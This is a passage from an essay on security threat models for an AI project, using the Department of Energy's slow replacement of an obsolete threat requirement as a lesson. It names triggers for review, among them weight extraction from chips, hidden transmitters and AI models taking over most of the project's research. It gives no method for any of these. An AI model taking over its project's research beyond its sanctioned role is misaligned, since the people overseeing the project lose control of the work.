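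Regular reviews are still useful, but a project should also agree in advance on events that trigger an extra one. These might include researchers reading weights from a data-centre chip at ten times the previous distance, a supplier finding a hidden transmitter, or the project's own models taking over most of its research. Each trigger should lead to a decision by a fixed date. DOE's officials knew that their requirement was obsolete and still took 21 months to replace it.

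Temporary measures are a poor substitute. While DOE's sites waited for the new requirement, they stayed on higher alert, which cost each site $18,000 to $200,000 a week in unplanned spending. Guards worked so much overtime that they became tired and trained less, and one site postponed buying weapons that could stop armoured vehicles. The new requirement then caused confusion because DOE said that it took effect immediately but that sites would carry out much of it in 2005 and 2006. Many sites assumed that inspectors would use the old standard until then. A revised threat model for an AI project should state what must change the week it is issued, what can wait for construction, and which standard inspectors will use in the meantime.

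Planners should be able to lower their estimate of the threat as well as raise it, for instance if cleared engineers spend a year trying to extract data from a shielded cluster and fail. But a budget cut isn't evidence that the threat has fallen, so if money runs short, the project should keep its threat model unchanged and have the official who approved the cut accept the extra risk in writing.
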